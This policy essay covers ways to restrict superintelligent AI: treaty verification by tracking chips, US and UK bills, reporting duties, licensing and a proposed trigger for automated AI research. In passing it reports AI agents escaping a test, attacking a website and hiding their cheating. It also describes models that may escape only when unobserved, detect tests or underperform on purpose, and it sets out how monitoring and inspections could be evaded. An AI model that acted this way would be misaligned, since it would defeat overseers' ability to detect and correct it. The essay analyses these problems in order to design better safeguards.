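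Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, thinks governments' interests are closer than this suggests. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, he argues that no state gains from a technology that nobody can control. He wants Britain to ban superintelligence at home and then build a coalition of countries to do the same.

Browne's argument depends on what each government believes about control and about its rival. Suppose a government values winning the race at 100, losing it at −100, and a superintelligence that escapes control at −1,000, whoever builds it. If neither side builds one, it gets zero. It should prefer a ban that both sides obey whenever the chance of losing control is above one in eleven, or about 9%. But if it expects its rival to build a superintelligence anyway, staying out gives up the chance of winning and leaves the danger in place,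 so the government should race even if it thinks the chance of disaster is 50%. A country could agree with everything Browne says about the danger and still refuse to stop until it can check that its rival has stopped.

### Counting chips

A government could check for large training runs by looking for the hardware, because a developer can finish one in a reasonable time only by dividing the arithmetic among many chips. Suppose a company wants to do 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the limit in Sanders and Casar's bill, in three months. If an H100 chip does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, it will do about 7.8 × 10²¹ in three months, so the company needs about 130,000 chips. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, they would draw about 180 megawatts, as much as 150,000 American homes.

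A building like that is hard to hide. Miotti notes that the Federation of American Scientists used free satellite images to track the construction of a large data centre in the United Arab Emirates. The chips are also hard to get unnoticed. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced ones, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands can build, and Nvidia produces most of the best designs.

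But satellites would not be enough to enforce the model treaty, because its limit is a thousand times lower. A run of 10²⁴ operations in three months needs only about 130 chips and 180 kilowatts, which is less than a large supermarket uses. Scher and colleagues therefore want governments to know where the chips are.

Treaty members would start by finding existing chips, using sales records, compulsory declarations, electricity data, intelligence services, whistleblowers and inspections. They could not rely on owners to come forward, because China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding chips. Governments would track new chips from the factory and stop exports to countries outside the treaty. Any cluster above the treaty's 16-chip limit would have to be in a monitored facility.

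Inspectors there would have to find out what the chips were doing, since the same chips can run an existing model or train a new one. At first they would need regular physical access. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms in the chips could later do much of this monitoring, with fewer visits. For medium-sized training runs, which the treaty allows, inspectors would also check that the developer was using approved methods, because an unfamiliar method might indicate forbidden research. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so governments could interview them.

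ENMOD has no such inspections. Inspectors would have struggled to find evidence anyway, since a farmer and an army can seed clouds with the same chemical. The treaty could do without inspections because hardly anyone had a reason to cheat. That was not true of the ban on germ weapons, and superintelligence looks more like germ weapons in this respect. A treaty on AI would therefore need inspections more than ENMOD did, but inspectors would also have more evidence to find.

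### What would defeat the inspectors?

If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the largest cluster that governments could safely leave unmonitored would shrink from 16 chips to about five after one year and two after two years. After three years, even a single chip would exceed the limit. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that monitoring them would be feasible or desirable.

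Progress can also come in jumps. One estimate is that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Another invention like that could make the treaty's limits obsolete before inspectors knew about it. The treaty restricts research to prevent this, but new ideas are harder to monitor than manufactured goods.

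A developer could also divide the work among several sites. Chips in one training run normally exchange data constantly, so companies put them close together. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind described DiLoCo, a method that trained a small language model just as well with 500 times less communication. If a similar method worked at larger scale, eight clusters of 16 chips could together finish a run of 10²⁴ operations in about three months. No cluster would be large enough to need monitoring, and all the chips would cost about $4 million at 2025 prices. The run would still be illegal, but inspectors would have to learn of it from a seller, an informant or the network traffic.

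Hidden government sites are a different problem, because a state can forge sales records and silence witnesses. Scher and colleagues think that large secret facilities probably don't exist yet, but that governments may build them once they see what superintelligence would mean for their power. A country could also leave the treaty openly and restart training on chips it had been allowed to keep. If governments destroyed the chips and the chip factories instead, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues decided against destroying them so that people could keep using existing AI. That makes the treaty easier to accept, but it also lets a defector resume training sooner.

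Miotti expects the resources needed for superintelligence to become too small to monitor, perhaps within a few years. The main reason AI is easier to restrict than embryo editing may therefore be temporary.

### Would a ban move the work elsewhere?

The Center for Data Innovation, the part of ITIF for which Castro made his case, thinks a ban could not be enforced even now. Inside Telecom's *Banning Superintelligent AI Is a Terrible Idea* summarises the Center's argument that the United States cannot control research in other countries, or outlaw computation any more than it can outlaw mathematics. The Center concludes that a ban would push the work underground or towards less trustworthy governments, and amount to "unilateral disarmament".

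This objection is serious for an American ban that no other country joined, and weaker for a treaty that included China and that inspectors could verify. Scher and colleagues estimate that under an American ban alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Whether developers could continue the work in secret under a treaty depends on how much computation superintelligence needs. They could hide 130 chips but not 130,000, and nobody knows which number is closer to the amount required.

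Castro also says that calls for a ban rest on speculation, which is hard to reconcile with the fear of disarmament. If superintelligence is a fantasy, China would gain nothing by pursuing it. The two claims are consistent only if the ban would also stop useful AI, as several current drafts would.

Sceptics doubt that rival countries could cooperate on a ban. Miotti argues that people had the same doubt about nuclear weapons, yet nobody has used one in war since 1945. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty let five powers keep the weapons they already had. A ban on superintelligence would require the leading countries to give up something they are still competing to build, and nuclear history is weaker evidence that they would agree to that.

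### Developers who ask for a slower race

In September 2026 some of the people running that race called for it to slow down. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. He proposed letting outside evaluators work inside AI companies, then coordinating the pace of development among democratic countries, and finally with authoritarian ones. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both backed him (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*).

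They were not asking for a ban. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Amodei had already ranked possible agreements with such states by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). A ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest, agreed testing before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. Even the speed limit would fall well short of the model treaty.

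All three men had money at stake. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and a shared limit on speed tends to favour whoever is ahead. Amodei wrote that developers could coordinate their pace without losing their commercial advantage. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused him of wanting to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. Musk's company sells Anthropic data centre capacity. OpenAI, however, postponed selling shares to the public that year while it worked on safety.

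The companies' self-interest affects which remedies they propose, though it does not make their warning false. Anthropic also wants the US government to keep the most advanced chips from China. That might preserve the American lead and make a secret Chinese project harder, but it also gives Beijing a reason to suspect that any agreement on the pace of AI development is meant to keep China behind.

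People without a model to sell have also asked for more time. The group that wrote *AI 2027* published a plan in July to spread the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so", according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

### What do voters want?

Miotti thinks political support for a ban is broader than many people realise. The signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence include Susan Rice, a national security adviser to President Obama, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. More than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers have called for binding limits on superintelligence, up to a ban.

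Polls also look favourable to a ban, but the wording matters. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll, 64% of Americans wanted superhuman AI either delayed until it is proven safe or never built. Only 5% supported the status quo, but the institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, described it as fast, unregulated development, and few people would choose an option described that way. In 2023 YouGov asked a blunter question for the AI Policy Institute, which also favours tighter rules, and 63% of American voters agreed that regulation should actively prevent superintelligence.

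Neither result shows how many people would still want a ban if China stayed out, or if the ban delayed a treatment they needed. AI's critics also don't all object to the same thing. AsiaOne reports that politicians of both parties were backing away from data centres in 2026 as voters complained about farmland, water and electricity bills. Those voters might support a moratorium on construction and have no opinion on superintelligence, while ControlAI's position is roughly the reverse. Almost everyone in Congress opposed cloning a child, but they failed to pass a law because they disagreed about what else to ban.

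## What can governments do short of a ban?

Legislators who disagree about what to ban may still agree that AI companies should report accidents, submit to tests or ask permission before releasing a model. In September 2026 the companies volunteered to do some of this. According to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI joined Anthropic in promising to slow down and paused training of its most capable models, and top executives signed a safety accord with President Trump. Meanwhile, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. In a letter to the Senate published by ARI (2026), campaign groups complained that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

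### Making companies report

In 2025 California and New York passed laws that make the largest AI developers disclose more about their work. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that July that the bills would require developers to publish their protocols for assessing and reducing risks and for securing their models. The laws also require developers to report serious incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

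Reporting requirements do little harm if superintelligence never arrives. Companies spend some staff time on them and may reveal something useful to rivals, but they don't have to stop work.

A reporting law can still miss important events. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the state laws generally count an incident only if it causes actual harm, such as a death, an injury or property loss, though they also cover some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face injured nobody, so whether OpenAI had to report the attack might depend on whether the agents' hiding of their cheating counted as deception.

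Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan tried to close this gap in July 2026 with the FRONTIER Act, which would give a developer 72 hours to report losing control of a model, even if no harm followed. The Canary Institute, in *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), takes this to cover any model that breaks out of a test environment. Such a duty might have brought out the news about the German website sooner. Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, cites a Reuters report that OpenAI officials knew for weeks that agents had taken over the site but kept quiet.

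The institute also points out how such a duty could fail. A developer may have fewer escapes to report because its models have stopped trying to escape or because they have learned to try only when nobody is watching, and outsiders can't easily tell which. The July bill gave the government no power to demand documents or summon witnesses. It didn't protect whistleblowers either, so an employee who reported a hidden incident could lose their job.

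An investigating body also needs a secure legal basis. In 2022 the US government created a board to investigate major cyberattacks, modelled on the agency that investigates plane crashes. Congress never wrote the board into law, and in January 2025 a government department dissolved it by memo while it was investigating the hacking of phone companies.

The European Union has stronger powers. Under its AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model's training passes 10²⁵ operations. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to evaluate such models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the OpenAI agents escaped during a test.

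### Deciding in advance what to do

Developers and governments can also decide in advance how they will respond to a reported capability. In 2024 Holden Karnofsky, who has since joined Anthropic, proposed doing this through "if-then commitments". Each commitment names a capability and a safeguard that developers must have in place before going further if a model has that capability. In one of his examples, a developer that found its model could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction would have to delay release until it had made sure customers couldn't use that ability.

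People can accept such a commitment without agreeing on a forecast. Kaplan could sign one about superintelligence even if he expects it never to be triggered. If he is right, the only cost is that of the tests.

The leading companies' safety frameworks roughly follow this pattern, but each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether it has crossed them. Specialists still disagree, for example, about whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration of research.

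A model that can detect when it is being tested can easily evade a trigger based on good behaviour. Hiding an ability is harder, because the model has to fail deliberately at tasks it can do. Evaluators can make this less likely by first training the model on similar tasks, which tends to bring out hidden abilities. They can also examine the model's work in real use, where there is no test to detect.

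Some proposed triggers don't depend on a measurement. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend a model after finding an imminent risk of a single incident causing at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of property damage. Anthropic's draft bill used similar figures, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). No test can show that such an incident is imminent. To suspend a model after the attack on Hugging Face, an official would have had to argue that an incident that killed nobody meant a far worse one was close, and the developer's lawyers would have disputed that.

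It also has to be possible to carry out the "then". A bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's office (*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). This would be cheap and useful for systems on a company's own computers, but it wouldn't work on a copy that someone had downloaded or stolen.

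### Permission before release

Under a licensing system, a developer has to wait for approval even if nobody has found anything wrong. OpenAI once supported licensing for powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, but lawmakers later turned to published safety frameworks instead.

Licensing does more harm than reporting if the danger never appears, because it delays every new model. A two-month review would use up a third of the commercial life of a model that rivals overtook in six months. Large companies could withstand the delay more easily than small ones, so licensing might also protect them from competition.

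The regulator also has to understand what it is approving. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that the staff and tools of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, limit how well a requirement for tests before release can work. An overstretched agency would have to delay safe models or approve ones it hadn't properly examined. The institute adds that government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new private industry, because there are only about five frontier developers.

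A licence for release alone also comes too late for dangers inside the company, so the rule has to cover internal use as well.

### Rules that expire

Legislators who aren't sure they need a restriction can give it an end date. An end date matters most for a moratorium, because more work is lost each year it lasts, and least for a reporting duty.

Temporary rules can become permanent in practice. Robert Peel brought back the British income tax in 1842 as a temporary measure. It still expires every April, and Parliament renews it each time. Temporary rules can also lapse because of unrelated political disputes. An American law that protected companies from lawsuits when they shared information about cyberattacks expired on 30 September 2025 because Congress had failed to agree on a budget. Congress revived it in November for less than three months.

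A sunset clause can also apply to only half of a bargain. An earlier draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill overrode fewer of them, but the Canary Institute noticed that if a court struck down the new federal duties, the override would survive, leaving companies subject to neither those duties nor the overridden state laws.

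Compulsory review helps if the law specifies what happens when nobody acts. Under the July bill, a provisional order suspending a model would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and officials could renew an order only after finding again that the risk existed. If they missed the deadline, the suspension would end. That protects companies from a forgotten order, but for something as dangerous as an uncontrollable system, legislators might prefer a restriction that stays in force until a published review and a vote end it.

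### Leaving room for research

The easiest way to spare researchers is to exempt small models. The July FRONTIER Act applied only to developers that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, which would leave out almost every university. California Governor Gavin Newsom objected to rules based on size when he vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. He wrote that small models could be "equally or even more dangerous", according to the Kiowa County Press. A year later he signed the state's current law, which also uses a size threshold.

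Size limits are harder to apply when researchers adapt other people's models. A draft statute by Dean Ball treats anyone who substantially modifies a model's weights as the developer of the new version. Under such wording, a university team that spent a month adjusting a large commercial model could take on duties written for the company that built it.

An exemption based on purpose would be easy to abuse, since an AI company can call almost anything research. It would be safer to base exemptions on how well researchers contain their experiments. For example, a laboratory could study dangerous abilities without a licence if its computers had no internet connection. Someone would have to check that the computers were offline, since a misconfiguration gave Anthropic's models internet access during their security tests.

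### Three bills in Congress

Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, but Obernolte has so far not formally supported it. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. The same week, Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor. As Hashim and colleagues explain, each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models.

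| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main tool** | Disclosure and outside checks | Licence before release | Government tests and safety standards |
| **Who tests the models** | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| **Automated AI research** | No direct limit | No direct limit | Regulator can require limits on the growth of capabilities, and human oversight |
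| **When it takes effect** | In the July version, duties begin when a developer's training passes 10²⁶ operations | Approval needed before each release | Emergency orders almost at once; most other measures after 18 months |

FRONTIER would do the least harm if the fears proved wrong, but it sets no binding federal safety standards. In the July version, only the organisations checking the top tier of developers (roughly five companies) had to refer an imminent danger to the commerce secretary, and a smaller developer's report could go unread.

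MONITOR is stricter because companies would need approval even when nobody had raised an alarm. Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) had argued in September for "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies. The organisations that check companies may struggle to stay independent if those companies choose and pay them.

SAFE goes furthest. It would cover models that a company uses only internally, and would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. Hashim and colleagues think the regulator's power to require human oversight would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. But most of the law would not take effect for 18 months. If the cybersecurity tasks that models can reliably finish kept doubling in length every five months, they would be about 12 times as long by then.

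None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. Jacobs called hers "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Three months earlier, Senate negotiators had been working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would also override state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

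### Britain looks for an alternative

The British government has ruled out supporting a superintelligence ban but has not settled on an alternative law. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government was considering narrower measures against national security risks.

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, then argued that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already. His reasons were that the country lacks the electricity and data centres to build one, and that its copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, thought this overstated the law. A developer can train on material it owns or has licensed, and one that copies without permission is more likely to be sued than prosecuted.

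Copyright law also does little about training abroad. Getty Images dropped its claim over the training of Stability AI's image generator after accepting that there was no evidence the training had happened in Britain. Neither of Narayan's reasons would keep out a system built in another country.

In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a single AI regulator and for prior approval of high-risk systems. British regulators currently can't test a model before its release or block it, and companies cooperate with the AI Security Institute voluntarily. The committee's chairman, Alex Sobel, had introduced the bill to ban superintelligence six days earlier.

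The prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to begin with an international agreement. On 30 November his office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The G20 includes the United States and China, the countries that matter most. They might easily agree on the principle of human control, which Xi Jinping has already endorsed, but independent checks would be harder to accept. Burnham has also indicated that the principles should come before a British AI bill, which would leave British regulators without the missing powers during the negotiations.

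### Preparing for the damage

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the effort into resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They argue that attempts to stop dangerous AI from spreading fail as soon as one capable model gets out. Restrictions also concentrate AI in a few companies, so a mistake at one of them affects more people. Resilience measures such as better computer security and preparation for epidemics help no matter which model an attacker uses.

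This approach is useful even if the feared capability never arrives. Hospitals that fix their software are safer from human criminals, and faster vaccine production helps against natural diseases. A government could spend a lot on such measures without taking a position on superintelligence.

The main objection is that some harms leave no time to adapt. In 2020 scientists produced a Covid-19 vaccine faster than almost anyone had thought possible, but regulators did not authorise one until about eleven months after researchers published the virus's genome. An engineered disease could kill a great many people in that time. An AI system that could copy itself across the internet and resist removal might leave no time to recover.

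Narayanan and Kapoor argue that institutions adopt AI slowly, but hospitals and courts may be just as slow to adopt defences against it, which makes resilience harder to achieve. Attackers face bottlenecks too, but a criminal gang can adopt new tools without a formal procurement process. Resilience therefore works well against harms that arrive gradually or on a small scale, but poorly against a sudden loss of control.

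### A sample trigger

Automated AI research is a good candidate for a trigger because inspectors could start measuring it now. Another bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct CAISI to track how AI systems develop their successors. Rep. Whitesides's office presents it as a response to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked for tools to pace such work. Officials would still have to choose what to measure and when to act.

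One possible design uses two measures. The first is the share of a company's research computing that no person directed. Each month, CAISI's inspectors would pick 200 chip-hours at random from the logs of all chips not serving customers. For each chip-hour, the company would have to name the person who chose the experiment and approved its design before it ran. The second measure is how fast the company's models improve compared with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, the baseline METR used.

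| Stage | What sets it off | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Undirected share reaches 25%, or pace reaches twice the baseline | Inspectors move into the company and publish monthly findings |
| Hold | Undirected share reaches 50%, and pace reaches three times the baseline | For 90 days, a person must approve every large experiment and the company may not add chips to research |

During a hold, the company could still sell its existing models and do safety research. CAISI could renew the hold only by publishing new measurements.

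The thresholds are judgements, but there are reasons for them. With 200 samples and a true share of 50%, chance would usually move the result by no more than seven percentage points. METR put Anthropic's pace at 1.9 times the baseline, with an upper limit of 2.8. A result of three times the baseline would therefore be hard to dismiss as noise around last year's figure. Anthropic may already be close to a warning, which would give inspectors practice before they had to order a hold.

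The checks need to be monthly because the share could rise quickly. Anthropic estimates, using a somewhat different measure, that the share of research led by Claude rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. The share would reach 50% in about another six months if it rose steadily, but in only about five weeks if it kept growing by the same proportion each month.

If automated research never takes off, the trigger will have required little work. Checking each sample for two hours at five companies would take 24,000 hours a year, or about 13 full-time inspectors, plus the time of the engineers they question.

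A company could game the first measure by having an engineer approve hundreds of experiments without reading them. Inspectors could catch some of this by checking how long each approval took and asking the engineer to explain the experiment. One training run might also account for 40% of the chip-hours, so approving it could lower the share by 40 percentage points. Capping the weight of any one experiment at 5% would prevent that. The company could also move research to a contractor or label it as customer service, so inspectors would need to sample the chips used there too.

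The second measure is harder to protect from manipulation. A company could keep its best model out of the tests, or the model might do badly on purpose. Inspectors should test whichever model the company's own engineers use and compare the results with the model's everyday work. Even then, a company could automate all its research and avoid a hold by keeping its measured pace at 2.9. Legislators could remove the pace requirement, but they would then stop companies whose automated research was not speeding anything up.
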